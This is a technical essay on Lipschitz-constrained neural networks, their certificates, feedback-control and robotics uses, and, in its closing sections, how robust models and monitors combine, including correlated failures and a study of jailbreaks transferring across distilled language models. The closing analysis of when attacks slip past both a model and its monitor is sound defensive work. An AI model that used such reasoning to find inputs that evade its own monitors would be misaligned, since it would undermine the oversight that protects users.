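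The method works only for square matrices, not for convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions. It shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before and after the shift.

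This design can be trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes very large networks practical. However, Brau and colleagues point out that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the precision of the whole training process, not just the certifier's.

### Activation functions and expressive power

Orthogonal weights do not help much if the activation functions between them remove part of each change. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so small changes to those inputs disappear. Suppose half the neurons in each layer have negative inputs and a change spreads evenly across all of them. Each ReLU layer then halves the change's squared length, so after ten layers only 3% of the original length is left. A constrained network cannot compensate with larger weights as an ordinary network can.

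The absolute value function |x| is a simple example of the problem. It is 1-Lipschitz, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x), which stretches changes by a factor of √2, and the second adds the two results, which can stretch them by another √2. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore 2. If both layers must be 1-Lipschitz, this network can only produce |x|/2, which halves its margins.

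GroupSort, an activation function by Anil and colleagues, divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. The most common version, MaxMin, uses groups of two, so both (3, −1) and (−1, 3) become (3, −1). Sorting only rearranges the values, so none of them are lost. A MaxMin network can compute |x| with two 1-Lipschitz layers. The first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin puts the larger value first, and the second layer subtracts the smaller value from the larger and divides by √2.

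LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the neurons. When that share is one half, this is equivalent to MaxMin apart from a rotation before and after, because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the absolute difference between them.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with weights of bounded norm can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues note that the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to ℓ2, the norm most certificates use.

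ReLU regains its expressive power in residual networks. A convex potential layer with θ = −1 and b = 0 computes x + 2 · ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. The proof covers only functions with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of no such result for classifiers that output a score for each of many classes. The proof also doesn't show that training will find the right weights.

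### Losses that create margin

Ordinary cross-entropy loss does too little to enlarge a 1-Lipschitz network's margins. With two classes, its gradient with respect to the margin M has magnitude 1/(1 + e^M), which shrinks as the margin grows and doesn't depend on the radius the designer wants to certify.

The hinge loss, max(0, √2 · L · ε − M), includes the target radius ε. For L = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of ε = 36/255, the target margin is about 0.2. The loss is positive for examples whose margin M is below this target and zero for those already certified at that radius.

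A smoother alternative keeps cross-entropy but first subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature t. The correct class's original score must then be m higher than another class's for the two to count as equal in the loss. A typical offset is √2 · L · ε, the same target as before. A higher temperature makes the gradient shrink more slowly as the correct class's lead grows. According to Brau and colleagues, this raises certified robust accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

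GloRo, the method by Leino and colleagues whose published code issued false certificates, adds a class that means "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. Suppose the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.7, and the budget ε is again 36/255. If L is 1, the extra class scores 1.9 and loses, so the prediction is certified. If L is 2, it scores 2.1 and wins. Training with cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, therefore rewards a larger margin and a smaller L. A later version, EMMA, adapts the offset to each image's closest rival class.

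Demanding large margins everywhere can backfire. Lai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average margin loss that rises as a network's capacity falls, and a small Lipschitz constant limits capacity. An earlier loss simply rewarded every correctly classified example in proportion to its margin, so easy examples could continue to lower the loss after they had ample certificates. Their alternative, the logit annealing loss, is

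−T · (1 − p)^β · log p

where p is the probability of the correct class after an offset and a temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β makes the loss fade faster for examples that are already safe. If β is 2, for instance, an example with p = 0.5 keeps a quarter of its loss, but one with p = 0.9 keeps only a hundredth.

On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the added margin reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. The margin reward also increased the variance of the radii from 0.073 to 0.100, while logit annealing kept it at 0.080. This supports the idea that the margin reward made the network use too much of its capacity on easy examples, though the gain in the median is modest.

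### Training the product bound until it is tight

Special layers exist largely because the product of the layers' constants is far too high a bound for an ordinary network. Another option is to train with a tighter bound. Semidefinite programming, a method for optimising over matrices, can calculate one from the limits on an activation function's slope. But ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, note that the computation required grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons multiplies it by about eight. They also show how to split the problem into one small problem per layer, but the solution to each is the layer's squared spectral norm, which gives the product bound again.

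In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the simple product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, K, as the bound and train the network to reduce it. They minimise the classification loss plus μ · K. Every 200 steps, they multiply μ by K divided by its target, so μ doubles when K is twice the target.

This can work because many sets of weights compute the same function. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged but changes the spectral norms. For a small MNIST network, Kuang and colleagues searched for the best such rescaling and lowered the product of the norms from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. That alone would enlarge every certificate by 22%. Semidefinite programming reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

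They prove that minimising the product makes it tight only for networks that have no activation functions and whose layers together leave the input unchanged. In this case the lowest possible product is 1, the true constant, and reaching it requires every layer to stretch all directions equally. For practical networks, they combine the penalty with a new activation function that replaces each value v with the pair cos v and sin v. The squares of the two slopes always add up to 1, so a very small change in v produces a change of the same length in the output pair.

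This combination reached the lowest training loss at seven of the ten Lipschitz limits tested, which ranged from 10 to 100. CPL did better at the three strictest limits, where robustness matters most. The penalty is also less strict than a built-in limit, and one trained network had a product of 77.60, slightly above its target of 77.43. All the experiments used MNIST, and the classifiers were compared on training loss, not certified robust accuracy. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit, so the results are weak evidence of how the approach would perform on harder images.

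## Feedback control: when a component's guarantee covers the system

In feedback control, a network's output affects its next input, so an error can return through the machine and grow, and a proof has to cover the whole loop. Even so, a limit on a network's sensitivity helps the surrounding system most in this setting, because control engineers have known since the 1960s how to combine such a limit with a similar one for the machine.

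### The small-gain condition

A controller with Lipschitz constant L reads a sensor and sends commands to a machine, called the plant. The plant's gain, g, is the largest factor by which it can turn a change in the commands into a change in the measured quantity, with each change measured at its peak over time. If the sensor reading is wrong by d, the commands change by at most L · d and the measured quantity by at most gL · d. The sensor picks up this change, so it goes round the loop again and adds at most (gL)² · d, and so on. If gL is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the total stays finite.

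To find the total, let y be the largest deviation of the measured quantity from the course it would have taken without the sensor error. The controller's input is then off by at most y + d, which gives

y ≤ gL · (y + d), and therefore y ≤ gL/(1 − gL) · d

With a plant gain g of 0.8 and a controller sensitivity L of 1.1, gL is 0.88 and the loop can magnify the sensor error 7.3 times. With L = 0.5, gL is 0.4 and the factor falls to 0.67. Roughly halving the controller's sensitivity therefore reduces the worst case to about a tenth, whatever caused the sensor error. At L = 1.25, gL reaches 1 and the argument gives no bound.

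The calculation needs a proved upper limit on L, and it can fail to prove stability if that limit is too loose. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a small-gain condition to prove that two runs of the same loop converge even if they start differently, and takes L from an estimation algorithm. If the true constant is 0.5 but the algorithm returns a limit five times too high, as the product bound was for Scaman and Virmaux's smallest network, then gL appears to be 2 and the proof fails even though the loop is stable.

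Even with an exact L, the condition can reject stable loops because it ignores the direction of the feedback. Suppose each new value of a plant is 0.9 times the old one plus the command. A constant command of 1 eventually raises the value to 10, so g is 10. A controller that subtracts half the current value has L = 0.5, so gL = 5 and the condition fails. Yet the loop multiplies the value by 0.4 at every step and settles quickly. Deciding exactly whether a loop is stable is NP-hard even when the network has one neuron, according to proofs cited in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025).

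The argument also doesn't apply directly to a plant that is unstable without control, such as a robot that would fall over, because the plant's gain is infinite. If each new value is 1.2 times the old one plus the command, the controller has to cancel at least 0.2 of the current value to stop the growth, which a network with L = 0.1 can't do. For such plants, lowering the Lipschitz constant helps only up to a point. Engineers often use a conventional controller to stabilise the plant and apply the small-gain argument to what the network adds.

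### Proofs for a drone and for imitated controllers

*Neural Lander* (2018) trains a network on flight data to predict the forces on a drone flying close to the ground, where its own rotors disturb the air and simple physical models predict these forces poorly. The controller then compensates for the predicted forces. But the forces depend on the rotor commands, which the controller has yet to choose, so it feeds the previous command into the network to calculate the next one. This creates a loop inside the controller.

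Spectral normalisation limits how much the predicted force can change when the command changes. If this limit is low enough, repeated updates of the command converge. The same limit supports a proof that the drone's tracking error shrinks exponentially to a small remainder. The size of the remainder depends on the network's prediction error, so the proof also assumes a bound on that error. A Lipschitz constant alone cannot supply this bound, since a network that always predicts zero has a constant of zero and may be badly wrong. The proof covers the loop of controller and aircraft, and the work used a real drone.

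In *Neural-ESO* (2026), a smaller Lipschitz constant L allows lower gains in both the controller and the observer, a component that estimates quantities the sensors don't measure directly. The proof requires the two to reduce their errors faster than the connection between them feeds the errors back, and a smaller L weakens that connection. When this requirement is met, the errors are guaranteed to end up within a fixed bound, but they may not disappear.

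Another way to get a guarantee is to copy a controller that already has one. Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. This can take too much computation for a machine that must react quickly, so engineers train a network to imitate the planner. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) derives conditions under which the network's command stays within a prescribed distance of the planner's, and shows how the planner's safety and stability guarantees then carry over to the network.

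Nobody can check every state, but the network's Lipschitz constant makes it possible to bound its error between the states that are checked. Suppose the network and the planner each change their commands by at most 2 per unit of distance between states, and their commands differ by at most 0.01 at every point of a grid. If no state is more than 0.005 from a grid point, the commands differ by at most 0.01 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.03 anywhere. If the planner was designed to keep the system safe despite errors of up to 0.03 in its commands, the system therefore remains safe when the network replaces the planner.

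Without such a planner, the guarantee can be much weaker. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) study networks that imitate an expert's recorded actions. They prove that, for small enough ε, an observation error of up to ε lowers the total reward by at most α · L · ε, provided that the environment responds smoothly to changes of state and action. The factor α grows very quickly with the length of time over which rewards count. If the largest reward per step is 1, each later step counts 1% less than the one before, and the environment's constants are 1, then α is 10,000. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 100, which is the highest total reward possible, so here the theorem rules nothing out. The theorem also bounds only the loss of reward, which measures safety only as well as its designer defined it.

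### Humanoid robots: smoother motion without a safety proof

Robots that learn to walk in simulation often shake when they run on real hardware. Simulators commonly assume that motors respond instantly, so training can produce a policy (the network that chooses the robot's actions) that relies on abrupt changes of torque. Real motors can't follow these. Designers usually add penalties for fast or jerky motion to the reward, which takes a lot of tuning, or smooth the commands with a filter. In 2024, Chen and colleagues instead penalised the policy's sensitivity to its input. *DAMP* (2026), a more recent method for training humanoids, uses the same penalty, the average of

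‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

where π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s. Like the input-gradient penalties for classifiers, this doesn't set a limit.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation of every layer and multiplied the last layer by a coefficient that sets the overall limit. Training needed about 12 GB of graphics memory, compared with 19 GB for the gradient penalty. They tested the policies on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall and weighing 100 kilograms. The network sent torque commands to 12 leg joints 250 times a second. The table gives the average change in torque between successive commands and the squared error in following the commanded speed and turning rate, for walking forward and for turning on the spot.

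| Training method | Torque change, forward | Squared error, forward | Torque change, turning | Squared error, turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | Failed to walk | – | Failed to walk | – |
| Penalties in the reward | 13.7 | 0.018 | 10.7 | 0.012 |
| Gradient penalty | 16.3 | 0.016 | 4.5 | 0.006 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.4 | 0.032 | 3.5 | 0.015 |

The robot walked without visible vibration under both ways of limiting sensitivity, but some vibration remained with the reward penalties. It followed commands least accurately with spectral normalisation, both in the forward test and when walking and turning at once. The squared error of 0.032 for spectral normalisation in the forward test corresponds to a typical error of about 0.18, which is large compared with the commanded speed of 0.25 metres per second. Each test lasted only five seconds and the measurements varied widely,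 so small differences between the methods mean little.

The coefficient was 0.2 in these tests. In simulation, a coefficient of 1.0 left the motion jittery, and with 0.1 the policy failed to learn to walk. Shin and colleagues suggest that a very low limit leaves too little room for exploration during training. A standing humanoid is also unstable without active control, so a low enough limit must rule out the corrections that keep it upright, however well the training works.

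A single limit also treats every direction of movement alike. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, derive a separate limit for each direction from the stiffness that a designer wants. Their policy chooses target positions for the joints, and a conventional controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring. For one joint, the effective stiffness is

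K · (1 − αJ)

where K is the spring's stiffness, J is the change in the policy's output per unit of joint displacement, and α converts that output into a target position. Their α is 0.25. If a push displaces the joint and the policy moves the target in the same direction with J = 2, the joint feels half as stiff as the spring alone. With J = −2, it feels one and a half times as stiff. An ordinary Lipschitz limit drives J towards zero and the stiffness towards K, so it cannot reliably make the robot softer than its springs. He and Nakamura instead penalise the effective stiffness whenever it exceeds the target.

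They tested the result on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. When they dropped a 2.5 kg weight tied by a rope to its hand, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds, against 2.4 seconds for the baseline. When the robot stepped on soft pads, fluctuations in its body's rotation were about half as large as the baseline's (0.247 against 0.472). However, the baseline was weaker than a normal one, because He and Nakamura had removed its penalty on jittery actions and cut its other smoothness penalties to a tenth. In simulated walking, the new policies used less energy than the baseline and had less jitter in their commands, but more jitter in the joints' velocities. He and Nakamura also found that an ordinary limit of 2.0 was close to the lowest that worked, and that lower limits made control unstable.

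These experiments all measured smoothness, settling time and tracking, but none proved that the robot will not fall, because the policy's constant supplies only L in the small-gain condition. A value for g would have to come from a model of the robot, including its contact with the ground, where a footfall changes the motion abruptly. Shin and colleagues note that even their simulated smoothness measures did not always predict whether a policy would vibrate on the real machine, so they still had to test it there. The experiments suggest that a limit on sensitivity could replace a filter that smooths the commands, but neither team compared the two.

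### Guarantees for control by camera

A controller that relies on a camera uses a neural network to estimate the vehicle's position. The estimates are good as long as the vehicle stays near places in the training data, but the vehicle stays near those places only if the estimates are good. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) used a small-gain argument to resolve this circular dependence for vehicles whose motion follows a known linear model.

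Let R be the largest position error on the training data, and S the fastest rate at which the error grows as the vehicle moves away from a training position. Let D be the distance from the training positions that the vehicle would reach even with perfect estimates. Finally, let Φ be the largest factor by which the controller and vehicle together can turn estimation errors into displacement. Then

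error ≤ R + S · distance

distance ≤ D + Φ · error

If SΦ is below 1, substituting the first line into the second gives

distance ≤ (D + ΦR)/(1 − SΦ)

The guarantee holds if this distance is within the radius for which S is valid. Suppose that radius is 1 metre, R is 0.05 metres, S is 0.5 and D is 0.2 metres. A controller with Φ = 1 keeps the vehicle within 0.5 metres of the training positions. With Φ = 1.8, the formula gives 2.9 metres. Nothing is known about the network's errors that far from the training positions, so there is no guarantee. An engineer can fix this with a smoother network, which lowers S, or a more cautious controller, which lowers Φ but follows the planned route less closely.

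Small-gain conditions are often stricter than necessary, but Dean and colleagues proved that this one is no stricter than it needs to be for one class of systems. In those systems, whenever SΦ reaches 1, some estimation error with slope S stops the vehicle from settling at its target.

The experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator, with dashboard-camera images and a simplified model of the vehicle's motion. One of the perception systems was a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. Across 200 runs, controllers designed with the condition kept the vehicle near the training data, while standard controllers drove it away from the data until perception and control failed. Both kinds of controller used the same perception system, so the difference came entirely from the controller.

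The guarantee depends on S, which Dean and colleagues estimated by sampling many positions around each training point. Their estimate of S is an upper limit only if the error is also smooth between the samples, which they assume. They also assume that each position always produces the same picture. Fog or an attacker's sticker breaks this assumption unless its effect on the position estimate has a known limit, and a Lipschitz-constrained network can provide one for small changes to the picture. If altered pixels can shift the position estimate by at most 0.1 metres, R rises from 0.05 to 0.15 in the example above, and the vehicle stays within 0.7 metres instead of 0.5.

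### The price in accuracy

Limiting the response to a sensor also means making less use of it when it works well. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, proved this for linear filters, which estimate a vehicle's state by combining a prediction with a new measurement. The Kalman filter, the standard choice, weights the two according to how noisy each is, to minimise the average squared error.

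Suppose that, in a single step, a filter combines a prediction with an error variance of 1 and a camera measurement with a noise variance of 0.25. If the camera has weight K, the variance of the combined estimate is (1 − K)² × 1 + K² × 0.25. The best weight is 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.20, while a weight of 0.5 gives 0.31. If rain then raises the camera's noise variance to 2, the variance rises to 1.32 with a weight of 0.8 but only to 0.75 with a weight of 0.5, so the filter that was best in clear weather is now the worse of the two.

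Al Makdah and colleagues define sensitivity as the rate at which the squared error rises with the sensor's noise. They proved that the lowest achievable sensitivity falls steadily as the designer accepts more error in normal conditions, from the Kalman filter at one extreme to a filter that ignores the sensor at the other. In simulations of a vehicle following a path, the Kalman filter outperformed a more robust filter when the noise was close to the level it was designed for, but did worse when the noise was much greater. The researchers also found the same trade-off numerically when they measured the performance of the whole loop.

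The theorem concerns the average effect of changed noise, not the worst disturbance an attacker could find, so it doesn't prove that Lipschitz-constrained networks must lose accuracy. It also applies only to a filter with a fixed weight. A system that uses a monitor to detect the rain and then lowers the weight can be accurate in clear weather and robust in bad weather.

### Controllers designed for fragile perception

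The opposite strategy leaves the perception network unchanged and makes the controller tolerate the network's errors. Many such controllers use a barrier function, whose value is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A safety filter checks each command and, if the command would make this value fall too fast, replaces it with the nearest acceptable one. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly the value may fall. But the filter relies on an estimated position, so it can approve a dangerous command if the estimate is wrong.

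In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) add a margin to a safety filter, proportional to the largest possible estimation error. Stronger commands need a larger margin because their effect depends more on where the system really is. They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, the Segway left the safe region under the ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the new one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the tilt. The largest estimation error in that run was 0.201, just above the 0.2 the filter allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly cover it.

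Robust perception is still useful here. A smaller possible perception error allows a smaller margin, so the filter interferes less with the driver's or planner's commands. If the error is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the filter. Even with a better network, the filter is still needed because other problems, such as a bad plan, could take the system out of the safe region.

A constant margin can be wasteful if perception is unreliable only in certain places. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) used a statistical model to turn each perceived state into a set of likely true states. They then trained a controller and a barrier function together so that the controller's command would be safe for every state in the set. Where training failed because the set was too large, they collected more data, but a rough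 estimate was good enough far from the edge of the safe region.

The tests used three simulated systems, each started from positions where it would leave the safe region within a second if left uncontrolled. Without the statistical model, 58% of runs became unsafe for a simple vehicle, 85% for a cart balancing a pole and 61% for a car keeping its lane with a camera. Controllers designed with the model tolerated the perception errors, and collecting data where it was most needed reduced the number of samples required.

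The set contains the true state with 95% confidence at any one moment, so the result is not a proof for a whole journey, despite the word "certifiably" in the title. If errors at different moments were independent, the set would have only a 0.6% chance of containing the true state 100 times in a row. This figure is only an illustration because real errors tend to persist, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that extending the guarantee to whole trajectories needs further theory. Training also checks the barrier condition only at sampled states.

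*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* applies a similar idea to an existing system at run time, without retraining the perception network or the controller. A second model takes the perceived distances and angles and produces a set of possible true states. The method then gives the controller the most dangerous state in the set in place of the measurement. For example, if the car ahead might be 15 to 25 metres away, the controller brakes as though it were at 15. The method provably keeps the controlled car safe as long as the true state is always in the set and a command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

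The tests covered 54 simulated driving scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception networks, it hit the car ahead or left its lane in 45, all in fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and caused no failures in the nine that were already safe. The corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average. In the 12 remaining failures, the true state fell outside the predicted set. Across the test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

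In the notation introduced at the start, F(ordinary, off) was 45 out of 54 and F(ordinary, on) was 12 out of 54. The protection prevented most failures without changing the fragile network, although five of the six weather conditions were deliberately severe. The experiment didn't include a more robust network, so it doesn't show whether one would have made the correction unnecessary or prevented the 12 remaining failures.

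## How much protection a more robust component can replace

Suppose an attack fools a model in 5% of attempts and a monitor misses 10% of those cases. The attack then gets past both in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of attempts. If a second model is ten times as robust, the attack fools it in 0.5% of attempts, so without the monitor it fails as often as the ordinary model does with the monitor. In the earlier notation, F(robust, off) equals F(ordinary, on).

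The 10% has to be a conditional miss rate, which is the share of attacks that the monitor misses among those that fool the model. Testing the monitor alone gives its miss rate among all attacks, which can be very different. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 50 fool the model and 100 get past the monitor. If the two kinds of failure are independent, about 5 attacks (0.5%) do both. If the same inputs tend to defeat both, the overlap might be 30, so the monitor misses 60% of the attacks that fool the model, and 3% of all attacks get through. Separate tests of the model and the monitor would give the same results in both cases, and would establish only that between 0% and 5% of attacks get past both.

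To replace a protection, a model must become more robust by a factor of one over the protection's conditional miss rate. That factor is 10 for a miss rate of 10%, but only 1.7 for a miss rate of 60%. For a permission limit that stops all but one in a thousand harmful actions, it is 1,000.

### Why failures overlap

Safety engineers met this problem long before neural networks, in systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 don't usually make a system that fails on one in a million. Some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on 0.1% of all demands, but both fail together on 1% × 10% ×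 10% = 0.01%, which is 100 times as often as one in a million. In general,

P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the two channels' average failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failing on a particular demand. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the same demands are difficult for both.

Programs written by separate teams can still fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

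### How hardening changes the value of a monitor

Training a model to be more robust makes it fail less often, but it may also remove some kinds of failure and leave others, which changes the monitor's conditional miss rate. In the table, hardening reduces successful attacks from 50 to 5 in both cases, but the 5 that remain are different in each.

| Model | Attacks that fool it, out of 1,000 | Of these, missed by the monitor |
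|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 5 |
| Hardened, conspicuous attacks remain | 5 | 0 |
| Hardened, inconspicuous attacks remain | 5 | 5 |

If hardening leaves only conspicuous attacks, the monitor stops all of them and is still worth having. This could happen when training makes the model robust to small disturbances, because attackers then need larger ones, which an anomaly detector catches more easily. If only inconspicuous attacks remain, the monitor no longer prevents anything, but hardening hasn't helped the monitored system either, because the same 5 attacks got through before. A benchmark of the model alone would show the same tenfold improvement in both cases.

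False alarms are another reason to reconsider a monitor once the model improves. In Littlewood and Rushby's analysis, the benefit of a second channel depends on how often real demands occur, but the harm from its false alarms doesn't. Suppose a system processes a million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks, and the monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of the others. With the ordinary model, the monitor prevents 45 failures and raises about 1,000 false alarms, or 22 for each failure prevented. With a model ten times as robust and the same conditional miss rate, the monitor raises 222 false alarms for each failure prevented. That may still be acceptable if the failures are collisions, but probably not if they are mislabelled photographs.

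### Shared failures among robust components

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often images built to defeat one robust system also defeat another. It used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 500 test cases that every compared system originally got right. The attack had no access to the second system.

The overlap was largest among purifiers, programs that try to remove disturbances from an image before a classifier labels it. Wang and colleagues tested eight, from simple blurring to diffusion models, each in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. An ordinary attack on the classifier succeeded on 16% of images on average. Images built to defeat a ninth purifier also defeated the other eight in 58% to 96% of cases, averaging 79%. The paper's headline figure of 80.4% also includes the classifier without a purifier. The shared classifier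 doesn't fully explain these success rates, because images built to defeat a simple blur defeated four of the five diffusion purifiers in only 7% to 13% of cases.

The other experiments compared ordinary classifiers, adversarially trained classifiers and image encoders, which are the parts of vision-language models that turn pictures into numbers for the language model.

| Type of system | Attack success rate on the system the images were built for | Attack success rate on other systems of the same type |
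|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifiers (images built for ResNet-50) | 100% | 1.4% to 3.6% |
| Adversarially trained classifiers | 14.2% to 42.0% | 1.4% to 13.6% |
| Adversarially trained encoders | 12.8% to 13.8% | 6.0% to 11.8% |

The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", fits the purifiers much better than the classifiers. Even the most successful transfer attack between robust classifiers failed on 86% of images. But using the encoder SimCLIP as a backup for another, FARE, would add almost no protection. Images built to attack FARE also defeated SimCLIP in 11.6% of cases, compared with 12.8% for an attack aimed directly at SimCLIP. All the encoders share an architecture, and in the tests they fed the same language model.

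Wang and colleagues did not study detectors or transfer between different types of defence. They expect detectors to behave differently. Their results are therefore a reason not to use several similar robust components as backups for each other, but they don't give the conditional miss rate of a monitor that works on another principle.

Training unrelated to robustness can also lead models to share failures. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) studies distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's outputs. It estimates how many distinct inputs an attacker needs to make every model in a pool fail on at least one of them. For six models, the number is 1 if a single input defeats them all and 6 if each model needs a different input.

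The researchers used harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and counted a model as defeated when a separate classifier judged its answer harmful. They tested each pool before distillation, after training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, and after further training on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs.

| Pool | Inputs needed before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
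| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Some of the decline could be because each model became easier to defeat. In a third pool of ten small models, the number of inputs needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. This suggests that the failures also overlapped more. But the counts are upper limits, because the search for attacks can miss inputs that defeat more models at once. If the search worked better on the retrained models, the count would fall even without more overlap.

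The study didn't test a model together with its monitor, but many monitors for language models are themselves language models. If a model and its monitor learned from the same teacher, their failures may overlap more than one would expect from their different names and developers.

### A simple layer that may never fail

Littlewood and Rushby show how to avoid the problem of difficult demands when one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail in a safety-critical way. Their work grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main channel had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The second channel was hard-wired and did much less, so someone could at least conceivably claim it was perfect.

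Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it has a fault. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple channel has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so hard demands can't make the two events correlated. The chance that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

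Assessors don't know these probabilities exactly, and a misunderstood requirement or a broken shared sensor could defeat both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A · p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B as plausible, cautious values, which gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. To match this total without the simple channel, the complex one would have to become 100 times as reliable, assuming the common causes remain. If the simple channel stays, the same improvement reduces the total only to about 10⁻⁵, because C then accounts for nearly all of it.

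An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 had a failure of this kind. Two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier was in charge. It computed the correct commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The fuel transfer and the alarm both failed because the system wrongly treated the computer in charge as healthy.

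In a system with a neural network, the network can only be the complex channel. The simple channel might be a permission limit, because engineers can inspect or formally verify the short piece of code that enforces it. The bound then applies only to the failures that the limit is meant to prevent.

### How many trials a claim needs

To remove a monitor because the model has improved, an engineer needs evidence that the model's failure rate is low enough. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

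n ≈ 3/p

failure-free trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. For 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60 |
| 0.5% | 600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion |

In the opening example, the robust model would have to withstand 600 attacks without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have only a 5% chance of passing. Even a model with one-tenth that failure rate would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

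Testing the layers separately doesn't necessarily save work. The monitor has to catch 30 successful attacks in a row to show that its conditional miss rate is below 10%. If attacks fool the model 5% of the time, collecting 30 successful ones takes about 600 attempts.

The trials must also resemble the inputs that the system will receive in use. This is a reasonable aim for weather or sensor noise, but an attacker can search for an input that causes a failure and then use it repeatedly. Six hundred failed attacks therefore support a claim only about attacks of the kind tested.

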